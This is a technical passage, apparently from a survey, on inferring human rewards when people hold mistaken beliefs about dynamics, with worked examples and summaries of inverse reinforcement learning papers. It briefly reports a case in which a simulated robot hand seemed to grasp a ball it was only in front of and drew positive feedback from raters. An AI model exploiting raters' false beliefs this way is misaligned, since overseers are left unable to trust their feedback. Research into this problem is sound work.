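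### Calibrating on known rewards

Inverse soft Q-learning used tasks with known goals to learn a person's beliefs, and it needed several such tasks to rule out degenerate answers. The joystick example shows why one task may not be enough. An observer who knows that the effort cost is 0.75 can rule out Ana but can't tell Ben from Cal. Both hold back, Ben because he thinks pushing achieves little and Cal because he thinks a small push achieves a lot.

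Economists can sometimes calculate a reward from data other than choices. In his work on firms' beliefs, Aguirregabiria distinguishes cases where researchers have only the firms' choices from cases where they also have data on consumers' demand or firms' costs. With both demand and costs, researchers can work out what each choice would earn and treat profit as the reward, though they still have to assume that profit is what the firm wants.

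At the fork, a choice with known stakes can reveal the traveller's preference without revealing their belief. Let τ be the amount of randomness in their choices, which the earlier calculations set to 1:

```
log-odds of left = [(2p−1)/τ] · (rA−rB)
```

The observer first offers the traveller one point more at A than at B. Suppose the traveller goes left 69% of the time. The log-odds are 0.8, so the factor in square brackets is also 0.8. If the traveller then goes left 80% of the time when the destinations have unknown values, the log-odds are 1.39 and the reward difference is 1.39/0.8 = 1.73 points. A traveller who had the signposts backwards would go left only 31% of the time in the first test. The factor would be −0.8, and the observer would correctly infer a preference for B from the same 80% rate in the second test.

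The observer still can't separate belief from randomness, because the factor is 0.8 for someone with p = 0.9 and τ = 1, for someone with p = 1 and τ = 1.25, and for someone with p = 0.7 and τ = 0.5. Separating p from τ matters only for other questions, such as what the traveller will do after learning for certain that left leads to A. These three people would then go left 85%, 80% and 97% of the time.

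### Learning the whole planner

Known rewards can also reveal errors that nobody anticipated when building the model. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to act as the person's planner, predicting what the person would do from a map and a reward function. To infer an unknown reward, they held the trained network fixed and adjusted the reward until the predictions matched the person's behaviour.

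They tested this on simulated people in 14 × 14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. One method had 7,000 examples with known rewards and had to infer the rewards in 1,000 more. A second method had 8,000 examples with no known rewards. This second method started with a network trained to copy an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

Two of the simulated people had mistaken dynamics. The overconfident one thought that the likeliest result of a move was even likelier than it was, and the underconfident one thought the opposite. The table gives the reward that an optimal planner collected when it used the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the most it could have collected:

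| Simulated person | Assume optimal | Assume soft-optimal | Learn planner, some rewards known | Learn planner, no rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Overconfident, noisy choices | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 |
| Underconfident, noisy choices | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 |
| Average of all 12 types | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

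Across all types, including shortsighted and impulsive planners, learning the planner helped, and known rewards helped a little more. For the people with mistaken dynamics, known rewards gave no advantage. Their mistakes were mild enough that they usually still headed for good squares, so assuming they were nearly optimal was useful. That assumption would be less useful for someone whose beliefs about the dynamics were backwards.

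That assumption was also essential when no rewards were known. Without the optimal starting point, joint learning scored 2.6% on average, about what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

The neural network also introduced error. For the overconfident person without noise, an exact planning calculation that ignored the overconfidence scored 97.5%, well above every method in the table. Shah and colleagues concluded that the gain from learning biases was smaller than the loss from replacing exact planning with an approximate network.

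*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids this loss by training a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without learning a planner. The network learns from examples where both the behaviour and the reward are known. On Shah and colleagues' grids, it matched or beat the planner trained on known rewards for every type of simulated person.

They also tested it on a simulated robot arm. In one task, the demonstrations reached towards the place where an object should go but never picked the object up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance between the object and its goal, averaged over the attempt, compared with 90% for a robot trained on the true rewards. Standard imitation methods made no progress. The network could also learn from demonstrations that reached for the mirror image of the goal, an error much like having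 the controls backwards.

This took a lot of labelled data. The standard training set had 1,280 tasks, with 10,000 labelled states in each. In a harder version of the task, the demonstrations circled a point opposite the goal. The robot closed 78% of the distance in that version with the standard training set, but only 2% with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states in each.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a suitable network, their method does as well on average as the behaviour allows. This holds only if new behaviour comes from the same mix of people and errors as the training data. The method also doesn't remove ambiguity. Suppose half of the travellers in the training data have the signposts backwards, and as many prefer A as prefer B. For someone who goes left 80% of the time, the network should output a reward difference of zero, the average of +1.73 and −1.73.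 Because the network doesn't estimate people's beliefs, it can't predict how they will act after someone corrects their mistake.

### Watching one person as the situation changes

When the observer knows none of the rewards, changes in a person's situation can still help. Consider a worker who has two years left before retirement and can work long hours to improve their chance of promotion. In the last year promotion no longer matters, so their hours show only how they feel about the work. Suppose they choose long hours 30% of the time in the last year and 60% in the year before. The log-odds differ by 1.25. With a discount factor of 0.95, the following product must be 1.32:

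```
(believed increase in the chance of promotion) × (value of promotion)
```

The worker might think long hours raise the chance of promotion by 0.66 and value promotion at 2, or think they raise it by 0.33 and value promotion at 4. Choices from earlier years can help distinguish the two, because promotion is worth more when the worker has longer to enjoy it, while the believed chance stays the same. An, Hu and Xiao (2021) prove in *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations* that choices over several periods can identify both preferences and beliefs under certain conditions.

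Those conditions are demanding because the observer has to know the discount factor and the distribution of the random part of the payoffs, and the person's tastes and beliefs can't change over time. The last condition fails for a worker who tires of long hours as retirement approaches or who learns from colleagues' promotions.

In the 2018 working paper, An and colleagues applied their approach to American women's decisions about whether to work. They estimated that women with low household incomes overestimated the chance that their income would rise, while those with high incomes overestimated the chance that it would fall. With accurate beliefs, women on low and middle incomes would be more likely to work and those on high incomes less likely. The study estimated these beliefs from the women's choices, not their stated beliefs. If childcare costs, for example, also affected those choices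 and the model left this out, that effect could appear in the estimates as a false belief about income.

Observing someone in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics also identifies their reward up to a constant, according to a proof by Cao and colleagues that Rawat and Rust cite. A false reward can fit the person's behavior in the first environment only if their expectations about what happens next offset the error, and this offset usually fails when the dynamics change. The proof assumes that the person's beliefs match the dynamics in both environments.

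In the joystick example, nobody's first push changes if the experimenter secretly doubles the joystick's effect. Later pushes change as people learn, but interpreting them requires a model of how people learn. If the experimenter announces the change and everyone doubles their b, the gains separate immediately.

Training people until they know the joystick's true effect lets the observer infer their effort cost instead. Ben and Cal both reach a gain of 0.57, which gives c = 0.75, but each person's belief before training again has two possible values. If Ben's training is incomplete and his belief stops at 0.8, the observer infers a cost of 0.74, so the error is small in this example. Interfaces that add small test signals during use rely on similar changes.

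### Asking people what they expect

An observer can tell Ana, Ben and Cal apart with one question. When asked how far a push of 5 units will move the cursor, Ana says 5 cm, Ben says 2.5 cm and Cal says 7.5 cm. The observer can then work out each person's effort cost from their believed gain.

Economists have used this approach for decisions that people make only a few times in their lives. According to An and colleagues, Manski (2004) argued in a review for using survey data on expectations in models of choice. For example, someone who saves little for old age may expect to die young or may care little about their later years. An and colleagues cite a study by Heimer and colleagues in which people's stated chances of survival differed substantially from official statistics. According to that study, the difference led young people to save 30% too little and retirees to spend their savings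 15% more slowly.

*Subjective Mortality Risk and Bequests* (2004) tested whether such answers help to explain behaviour. It fitted a model of saving to data on older Americans, once with their own survival expectations and once with standard life tables. The version with their own expectations predicted wealth better in data left out of the fit. This suggests the answers reflect something that guides saving. But people in poor health may both expect to die sooner and spend more on care, so the answers could also predict wealth because they reflect health.

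People can rarely state a whole transition rule. According to the 2015 journal version, the survey asked about the chance of surviving to a target age, and the researchers estimated the chances for other years with a statistical model. Similarly, we can't tell from someone's answer about a joystick push of 5 units what they expect from a push of 50.

People's stated beliefs can also differ from the beliefs they act on. The players who steered as though a frozen video were live would have said, if asked, that it was delayed. That answer would have been correct, but it would have misled anyone using it to interpret their steering.

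### Changing beliefs without changing rewards

A sign at the fork can change what a traveller believes without changing what they want. Suppose it convinces them that left leads to A, and they then go left 85% of the time. If τ is 1, the reward difference is 1.73. Their earlier rate of 80% then implies that they used to think left led to A with probability 0.9. The method fails if the sign also advertises the view at A, because it then changes the reward too.

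Economists use the term "exclusion restriction" for the assumption that a variable affects either a person's rewards or their beliefs about the dynamics, but not both. *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games* (Aguirregabiria and Magesan, 2020) uses one to study what players believe about each other's actions. The same reasoning applies to beliefs about physical rules.

Imagine a shop owner who decides each season whether to open, and earns less if a rival opens too. The rival's costs affect the owner's decision only through what the owner expects the rival to do:

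| Rival's costs | How often the rival opens | How often the owner opens | Owner's log-odds of opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 27% | −1.0 |
| Medium | 50% | 55% | 0.2 |
| High | 20% | 69% | 0.8 |

The owner's log-odds are m − d·q, where m is the value of opening alone, d is the loss from competition and q is the believed probability that the rival opens. The true probability falls by 0.3 at each step. If the owner's beliefs were correct, the log-odds would rise by the same amount each time, whatever m and d are. They rise by 1.2 and then by 0.6, so at least one belief is wrong.

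This test can detect a false belief but can't identify which one is false. Aguirregabiria and Magesan also prove that reliable estimates of beliefs at several values of the special variable are enough to identify the rest. If the owner is right about the rival both when the rival's costs are low and when they are high, then d = 3 and m = 1.4. At medium costs, the owner must therefore believe that the rival's chance of opening is 0.4, when it is actually 0.5.

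The restriction would fail if a rival with low costs also charged lower prices. The owner would then lose more from competition when the rival's costs are low, so d would differ between rows.

An and colleagues use a related idea for tasks with no final period. Their method requires an additional variable that enters the reward linearly and changes over time by a rule the observer knows. Choices at different values of this variable then provide the equations that choices at different times provided for the worker near retirement.

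### When a partial answer is enough

Some applications don't require completely separating belief from reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of evidence as ruling out some rewards. They then choose the action that does least badly under the worst reward still possible.

Suppose a helper at the fork knows only that the traveller goes left 80% of the time and that the places differ in value by at most 7 points. Taking the traveller to A could leave them 7 points worse off, and so could taking them to B. Tossing a coin limits the average loss to 3.5 points. But if the traveller says they prefer A, and the helper can trust this, the helper can take them there with no loss, however strong the preference is and whatever the traveller believes about the road.

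*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that an observer can compare the values of two policies without identifying the reward, by using the logarithm of each observed choice probability in its place. This assumes that the person acts on the true dynamics. When the signposts are swapped, the method would rate going left 1.39 above going right, although going left is actually worth 1.39 less to the traveller.

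### Whether a calibration carries over

Most of these designs measure something in one situation and use it in another. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that people plan the same way across tasks. They expect biases to differ between kinds of task because people use different rules of thumb for them. Their simulations couldn't reveal this problem because each simulated person kept the same bias throughout.

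The observer's error depends on what changes between the test with known stakes and the real trip. Suppose the traveller is half as random on the real trip. The factor is then 1.6 instead of 0.8, so the observer estimates the preference at twice its true strength but gets its direction right. If the traveller understood the test road but believes the real one works the opposite way from how it does, the observer gets the direction wrong.

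An experimenter can also change Ben's motives, for example by telling him to hit the target in one push and ignore the effort. With no effort cost, the gain is 1/b, so Ben's should be 2. But if he still minds effort slightly, with c = 0.1, his gain is only 1.43 and the observer infers b = 0.7 instead of 0.5. Using that estimate to interpret Ben's ordinary pushes, the observer then infers an effort cost of 0.91 instead of 0.75.

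Calibration can also change the belief it is meant to measure, because people learn from seeing the results. Hiding the results reduces this learning. Rafferty and colleagues did something similar by asking people to plan whole spaceship flights in advance. Repeating the calibration after the main task would show whether the belief had changed.

Some evidence suggests that estimates from one situation can work in another. Rawat and Rust cite Todd and Wolpin (2006), who fitted a model of choice to the control group in a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. A successful prediction supports the belief and the reward as a pair, but a wrong pair can also predict well. An observer who mistook Ben for Ana would predict a gain of 0.33 after the effort cost doubled, close to Ben's actual 0.29. Announcing that the joystick is now twice as strong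 would be a better test, because the observer would predict a gain of 0.40 and Ben's would be 0.57.

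## Since 2020: biased beliefs in reward learning and the cost of ignoring them

People can also show what they want by rating what a robot does, but their ratings depend on what they think the robot could have done. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on slippery hardwood, so it cleans every room except the living room, which has a hardwood floor. An owner who doesn't know about the problem gives it a low rating for missing a room. A system that assumes the owner does know might conclude that they don't care much about the rooms it cleaned.

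### Learning from ratings

Gong and Zhang assume that a rater imagines how a good robot would behave and marks the real one by how closely it matches. For a demonstration of n steps, the expected rating is:

```
rating = top mark × [ π(a1|s1) · π(a2|s2) · … · π(an|sn) ]^(1/n)
```

Here π gives the probability that the imagined robot would take each action. It depends on the rater's reward function and on T_bel, which is now their belief about the robot's dynamics. If the top mark is 5 and the imagined robot would take each of three actions with probability 0.8, the rating is 4. If one of those probabilities is 0.1 instead, the rating falls to 2.

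At the fork with the swapped signposts, the traveller would give 4 to a robot that turns left and 1 to a robot that turns right. An observer who assumes that the traveller knows the road would infer that the traveller prefers B. The formula gives the first robot a 4 even if it ends up at B, because it scores the robot's choice and not the result. A real traveller might give that robot a lower score.

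The method has to infer both the reward weights w and the believed transition probabilities Θ. Computing the exact probability of every combination is too hard, so Gong and Zhang use variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution q to the exact one. Their q combines a bell curve over w with a separate distribution over the possible outcomes of each action in each state. The computer adjusts q to raise this average:

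```
E_q[ log P(ratings | w, Θ) + log P(w) + log P(Θ) − log q(w) − log q(Θ) ]
```

The first term favours guesses that predict the ratings, the next two favour guesses that seemed likely beforehand, and the last two keep q from becoming too narrow. In each round, the computer draws guesses from q, works out the imagined robot for each, predicts the ratings, and shifts q towards the guesses that did well. Unlike SERD, this method doesn't need to calculate how Q changes with each parameter.

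This q treats the reward and the belief as independent and has only one peak for the reward. At the fork, a traveller who wants A and believes p = 0.9 gives the same ratings as one who wants B and believes p = 0.1. Since q can't represent both explanations at once, it tends to settle on one, and the prior or the starting point determines which. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that several answers can fit the ratings and that inferring the belief makes this problem worse.

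They tested the method on a 7 × 7 grid with a reward of 5 in one corner and a penalty of 5 in another. The simulated rater either had up and down reversed or had all four directions mixed up. The table shows the distance between the inferred and true rewards, so lower is better:

| Method | Up and down reversed | All four mixed up |
|---|---|---|
| Infer belief and reward | 12.17 | 12.61 |
| Infer both with a version of SERD | 16.43 | 17.62 |
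| First method, but assume a correct belief | 26.72 | 23.96 |
| Standard IRL, which assumes a correct belief | 23.32 | 28.02 |

With up and down reversed, the two methods that assumed a correct belief inferred roughly the opposite of what the rater wanted. Standard IRL had also failed on the confused users that Reddy and colleagues simulated. The reward in this test depended only on the distance to the two corners, which left less room for ambiguity than an unrestricted reward would.

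### Coffee in the rain

In Gong and Zhang's user study, a robot had to fetch a cup of coffee. When it rained, the robot could use an umbrella to stay dry, but this might make it spill the coffee. One group of people rated a humanoid robot and another rated a mobile robot, and both robots gave the same seven demonstrations. After removing careless responses, the researchers had 12 people in each group. Before the demonstrations, these people had answered two questions on a scale from 1 to 5:

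| Question | Mobile robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| How much more likely is a spill with the umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 |
| How much do you care about the robot getting wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 |

Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.047 and p = 0.027). The researchers had decided that the humanoid would spill less often, so its appearance misled people. The method inferred from the ratings alone that people expected more spills from the humanoid and cared more about keeping it dry, which matches their answers. The version that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred that they cared less about keeping it dry.

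The evidence is thin, because the agreement concerns only the direction of two differences between small groups. Random guessing would get both directions right a quarter of the time. The robot's appearance also changed both what people expected and what they wanted, so it doesn't meet the exclusion restriction that economists use to separate beliefs from rewards.

Raters can also be wrong about what a robot has done. In a 2017 experiment, people watching a video sometimes thought a simulated robot hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball, and they gave it positive feedback. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose assigning such feedback to what the rater believed happened. If someone gives 5 points for a grasp that never happened, the system should learn that a grasp is worth 5 points and should not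 reward the actual movement.

This requires ratings that cover enough different beliefs. If a rater always thinks that a robot that grasped the ball also lifted it, we can learn from their ratings only how much they value grasping and lifting together. This also requires a model of the rater's beliefs, and nobody has a full list of the concepts people use when they judge a robot. Lang and Forré prove that a broader model can replace the exact one under certain conditions, but they haven't tested this on real raters.

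### When a mistaken person reveals more

If an observer knows exactly how someone is mistaken, the mistake can make that person's goals easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied this by changing different parts of the Bellman equation for a perfectly rational person:

```
V(s) = max_a Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) · [ r(s,a,s') + γ V(s') ]

Change max:  noisy choices
Change P:    illusion of control, optimism or pessimism
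Change r:    distorted feelings about gains and losses
Change γ:    short-sightedness
```

Two of their formulas distort the transition probabilities:

```
Illusion of control:  P_bel(s') ∝ P(s')^n
Optimism:             P_bel(s') ∝ P(s') · exp( ω · [ r + γ V(s') ] )
```

Suppose a step succeeds with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. With n = 2, the person thinks it succeeds with probability 0.97. With n = 0.1, they think the probability is only 0.38, which is the reverse of an illusion of control. A positive ω makes good outcomes seem likelier than they are.

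A simplified version of one of Chan and colleagues' examples shows how optimism can help the observer. Someone is standing on ice beside a hole, with one prize above them and another below. One prize is worth 4 and the other 1, but the observer doesn't know which is which. A step towards a prize succeeds with probability 0.8, ends in the hole with probability 0.1 at a cost of 10, and otherwise achieves nothing. The person can also walk away and get 2.5 for certain. They expect these average rewards:

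| | Step towards the 4 | Step towards the 1 | Walk away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 2.2 | −0.2 | 2.5 |
| Optimist (ω = 1) | 3.99 | 0.96 | 2.5 |

The person with accurate beliefs walks away no matter where the larger prize is, so the observer learns nothing about its position. The optimist heads straight for it, which shows the observer where it is. But if the observer wrongly assumes that the optimist knows the risk, they will conclude that the prize is worth at least 4.4, when this optimist would take the risk for any prize worth more than about 2.5.

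Chan and colleagues simulated people with each bias in 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. For every bias except the distorted feelings about gains and losses, at least one strength made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did. Optimism with ω = 3.16 was the most informative, followed by the n = 0.1 setting. The comparison used the best strength of each bias, and many other strengths made inference harder.

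Perfect rationality is also an easy standard to beat. If one action is worth θ and the other is worth nothing, a perfectly rational person always takes the first, whether θ is 1 or 3. A soft-optimal person takes it 73% of the time when θ is 1 and 95% of the time when θ is 3, so their choices show how much they want it. So some of the advantage can come from imperfect choices, without any false belief. At the fork, where the travellers are already soft-optimal, one who believes p = 0.1 reveals exactly as much as one who believes p = 0.9 if the observer knows the belief, while one who believes p = 0.5 reveals nothing.

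Using the wrong model of the person did far more harm than the biases themselves. A learner that treated biased people as noisily rational sometimes did worse than one that ignored their behaviour. A learner that ignores behaviour gives the true reward a probability of 1/64, whereas one with the wrong model can become almost certain of a false reward. Chan and colleagues scored learners by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the true reward, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. This may be one reason why ignoring overconfidence seemed less harmful in the simulations by Shah and colleagues, who measured how much reward a planner could earn with the inferred goals.

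In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

### How fast the error grows

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan proved that a nearly correct model of a person doesn't guarantee a nearly correct inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error between the two rewards is more than half the largest possible.

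Their example resembles a slider that runs from 0 to 1. The observer sees someone choose 1 and wrongly infers that they like high settings. The person likes low settings but is strongly drawn to an extremely narrow range around 1. They hardly ever choose a setting in that range because it is so narrow, so the observer's model describes their behaviour almost perfectly. The case is contrived because the odd attraction has to be exactly where the recorded choice was.

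Hong and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result:

```
average squared reward error  ≤  (2/c) · D
```

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's true behaviour and the behaviour the model predicts, averaged over the states the person visits. The result assumes that a single reward fits best and that the policies are "strongly log-concave", meaning that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, always curves downwards by at least an amount c. Informally, raising the value of chocolate never makes someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. The condition fails in the paper's small maze example, where going up is best when the reward is low or high but not in between.

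When the model is wrong only about the person's believed dynamics, D is at most 2|A|R_max/(1−γ)² times the largest error in those dynamics, where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. In the grid used in the experiments, this multiplier is 100,000. D must shrink as the belief model improves, but with such a large multiplier the bound gives little information about how large D is in practice.

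The value of c also matters a lot. Suppose the traveller at the fork values A 1.73 more than B and believes that left leads to A with probability 0.51, while the observer assumes 0.49. The traveller goes left 50.9% of the time, and the observer's model, given the true reward, predicts almost the same behaviour, 49.1%. Yet the observer infers a preference for B. This is consistent with the bound because c is only about 0.0001 here. If the traveller instead believes the probability is 0.90 and the observer assumes 0.88, the error in the belief is the same size, but the observer infers a reward difference of 1.82, close to the true 1.73.

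### The pessimistic reading

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring error by the numerical distance between rewards. At the fork, opposite kinds of help are needed for reward differences of +0.1 and −0.1, which are close together, and the same help is needed for +1.73 and +6.93, which are far apart. They also call log-concavity an "opaque" condition and point out that many rewards usually fit the data equally well.

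Their own measure compares how two reward functions rank all possible policies. It is 0 when the rankings are the same and at most 1. They prove that if the observer is wrong about the transition probabilities by any amount, no guarantee of a distance below 0.5 is possible. At 0.5, the two rewards are almost unrelated. They had presumed in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that nearly correct dynamics would lead to similar rankings. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also states the later, more pessimistic result.

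The proof allows the reward to depend on the action as well as the outcome. Suppose reaching A by the left road is worth 1 to the traveller and reaching B by the left road is worth −9. If left leads to A with probability 0.90, the average is exactly zero, so these rewards have no effect on an observer's predictions. If the traveller believes the probability is 0.88, the average is −0.2, which affects their choices. Multiplying both rewards by 100 makes the same small difference in belief matter 100 times as much.

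If the traveller cares only about the destination, assuming 0.88 instead of 0.90 changes the size of the inferred preference but not its direction. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid their negative result, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward. The two sets of theorems are compatible because Hong and colleagues' bound applies when behaviour responds smoothly and strongly enough to the reward, while Skalse and Abate's result covers every possible reward.

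### What ordinary mistakes do

Hong and colleagues' experiments suggest that ordinary mistakes in modelling a person are usually less harmful than the worst case. In three grids, a simulated person could either stop at a waypoint worth 1 or risk passing lava to reach a goal worth 3. Moves went astray 30% of the time, but the person underestimated this rate and so was more willing to take the risk. An observer who assumed the person knew the true risk misjudged the value of the goal. This error grew gradually as the person's behaviour moved further from the observer's model. The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, where simulated pilots misjudged the strength of their thrusters and the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad.

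They also recorded ten people playing the game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the group and treated its behaviour as the true human behaviour. They then mixed this network with a near-optimal player to make assumed human models of varying accuracy. The more of the network a model contained, the smaller the error in the inferred landing site.

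This is a fairly easy test, because mixing in more of the network always moves the model directly towards the right answer. A researcher improving a model of someone's beliefs may fix one mistake but leave another, or add a new one. The observer also had only one number to infer in each experiment. Still, the results show that real players' errors don't necessarily produce the extreme failures in the theorems.

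### Small errors with large consequences

A small error in an inferred reward can do great harm when a machine acts on it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example that doesn't require a false belief. People often choose something for what it leads to, as when they eat vegetables for their health. A learner that overlooks this may conclude that they enjoy vegetables.

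In the example, an agent has to pass through an unpleasant state worth −1 to reach a goal worth M, and then has to wait a long time before it can try again. Suppose M is 100 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. Repeating this cycle earns about 0.97 per step. If the learner mistakes some of the goal's value for a reward of 5 in the unpleasant state, staying there seems to earn 5 per step, while repeating the cycle seems to earn only 1.03. The learner therefore stays in the unpleasant state and actually earns −1 per step, the worst possible average. If people are also wrong about what leads to the goal, the learner may assign reward to steps that don't help reach it.

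Some recent methods try to work without an exact model of the person. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) require only a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible result. They keep every reward consistent with these limits and prove that adding demonstrators can only narrow the set. They also construct cases in which two standard methods keep a fixed error while theirs becomes as accurate as desired.

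The limit on the traveller's loss must be at least as large as the actual loss. With the signposts swapped, the traveller reaches A on 26% of trips, although 90% would be possible. If they value A 1.73 points more than B, they lose 1.11 points per trip. A limit of 1.5 keeps their true preference in the set, along with many false ones. A limit of 0.5 excludes it and allows anything from valuing A 0.78 points more to valuing B 3.1 points more. The observer no longer has to know what the traveller believes, but still needs to know how many points the mistake could lose them.

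More data won't necessarily correct a wrong model of the person. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covers experts who depart from the assumed model, for example by choosing more randomly than the observer thinks. Its guarantee then includes an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour, and more demonstrations don't remove this error.

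*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) deals with people who compare a system's responses. Earlier methods often used one rationality setting for all of a person's judgements, but this one lets the setting vary with the responses being compared. A positive setting, like any allowance for random choices, can't reverse an inferred preference, so it wouldn't correct the observer's mistake at the fork with the swapped signposts.

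## Since 2021: joint estimation in large and continuous environments

Most methods that infer a reward and a belief together have worked on small grids, where a computer can list every state. Herman and colleagues' exact gradient depends on such a list. Rawat and Rust point out that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of continuous quantities, because dividing each of d quantities into N levels gives N^d states. The Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that researchers often use for tests, has a state of 11 numbers. Dividing each number into only ten levels would give 100 billion states. Even the iterative form of the gradient, which requires less computation, would then take at least 10²² operations per parameter for a single pass.

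Earlier methods of avoiding this problem have limits. Reddy and colleagues' penalty on the Bellman error handles continuous states but is hard to extend to continuous actions, such as the force of a motor. Kwon and colleagues used a controller trained in advance across many possible internal models, which requires the researcher to already know the range of possible tasks. Wei, Zeng and colleagues aimed to remove both limits in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

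### A prior on the expert's accuracy

Their method starts from a record of an expert's states and actions. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each combination of reward and believed dynamics:

```
P(R, T_bel | record)  ∝  Π_t π(a_t|s_t)  ·  P(R, T_bel)

Prior:  P(R, T_bel)   ∝  exp( λ · Σ_t log T_bel(s_t+1|s_t,a_t) )
```

The prior favours beliefs that would have predicted the recorded moves, and λ sets how strongly. Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of steps gives the score that the computer tries to raise:

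```
score = average over the record of [ log π(a|s) + λ · log T_bel(s'|s,a) ]
```

When λ is zero, the belief can take any form that helps explain the expert's choices. A large λ forces it to match what really happened. Unlike an ordinary prior, this one keeps its influence as data accumulate, because every recorded move adds a term to it.

The fork with the swapped signposts shows the effect. Suppose the observer knows that the traveller values A 1.73 more than B, and has records of a great many trips. The traveller's choices point to a belief of 0.9 that left leads to A, while the recorded arrivals point to 0.1. The best-scoring belief depends on λ:

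| λ | Inferred belief that left leads to A |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.12 |

If the observer doesn't know the reward, even a tiny λ leads to the wrong preference, as Herman's similar prior did. The method therefore suits experts who understand their environment. Wei and colleagues leave priors for biased people to future work.

### Simulating paths instead of solving equations

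To raise the score, the computer needs the gradient of Q, as SERD does. Instead of solving a large set of equations for it, Wei and colleagues write it as an average over simulated paths, which start with action a in state s and then follow the policy π inside the believed dynamics:

```
Reward:    ∂Q(s,a)/∂θ_R  =  average of  Σ_t γ^t · ∂R(s_t,a_t)/∂θ_R

Dynamics:  ∂Q(s,a)/∂θ_T  =  average of  Σ_t γ^t · γ Σ_s' V(s') · ∂T_bel(s'|s_t,a_t)/∂θ_T
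```

Here θ_R and θ_T are the parameters of the reward and the believed dynamics. Suppose θ_R is a bonus for each step in the shade. If paths that start with the expert's action include a discounted average of 3 steps in the shade, and those that start with the policy's own choice include 1, the gradient is 2 and the computer raises the bonus. Similarly, the dynamics gradient changes T_bel so that the expert's actions lead to more valuable states and the policy's own choices lead to less valuable ones.

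For the robot tests, the whole procedure runs like this:

1. Train seven neural networks to predict the recorded moves, and keep the best five as the first version of T_bel.
2. Let the policy practise inside T_bel with the current reward.
3. Starting from recorded states, simulate some paths that begin with the recorded action and others that begin with an action the policy chooses.
4. Use these paths to change the reward by one small step and the dynamics by 50 small steps, then return to step 2.

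Here the policy only has to learn faster than the reward and dynamics change, so that it stays close to the best policy. An exact solution would require finding the best policy after every change.

### High rewards and optimistic dynamics

Wei and colleagues remark that high rewards and falsely optimistic dynamics can stand in for each other. Suppose an action has a reward of 1, and the person believes it has a 50% chance of leading to a state worth 10 and otherwise leads to one worth nothing. With γ = 0.9, its Q value is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. Someone who believes the chance is 80% gives the action the same value if its reward is −1.7. The general rule for swapping one belief for another is:

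```
R_new(s,a) = R(s,a) − γ Σ_s' [ T_new(s'|s,a) − T_bel(s'|s,a) ] · V(s')
```

This leaves every value and choice probability unchanged, but it requires a reward that can be set freely for each state and action. A reward built from a few features usually can't offset an arbitrary change of belief.

A test on a 5 × 5 grid shows the substitution happening. The expert walked from the bottom left corner to the top right, and only the top right corner carried a reward. From 100 recorded paths, the computer estimated how the reward was spread over the cells:

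| Method | Share of the reward placed on the true goal |
|---|---|
| Dynamics fitted first and then fixed | 0.36 |
| Joint estimation, λ = 0.001 | 0.21 |
| Joint estimation, λ = 0.5 | 0.43 |
| Joint estimation, λ = 10 | 0.41 |

With λ = 0.001, the fitted dynamics included diagonal moves that the grid doesn't allow, which tended to point towards the goal. Interpreted as the expert's beliefs, these dynamics would mean that the expert thought such shortcuts were possible.

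Wei and colleagues compare this weak setting to SERD, which is fair for a version of SERD with free beliefs. But Herman and colleagues' experiments used shared parameters and are closer to a λ of 1.

### Why a strong prior produces pessimism

The main finding concerns places that the record doesn't cover. In a soft-optimal policy, log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s). Adding this up along the expert's paths, with later steps discounted, makes most of the V terms cancel:

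```
average of Σ_t γ^t log π(a_t|s_t)

  =   average of Σ_t γ^t R(s_t,a_t)       reward the expert collects in the real world
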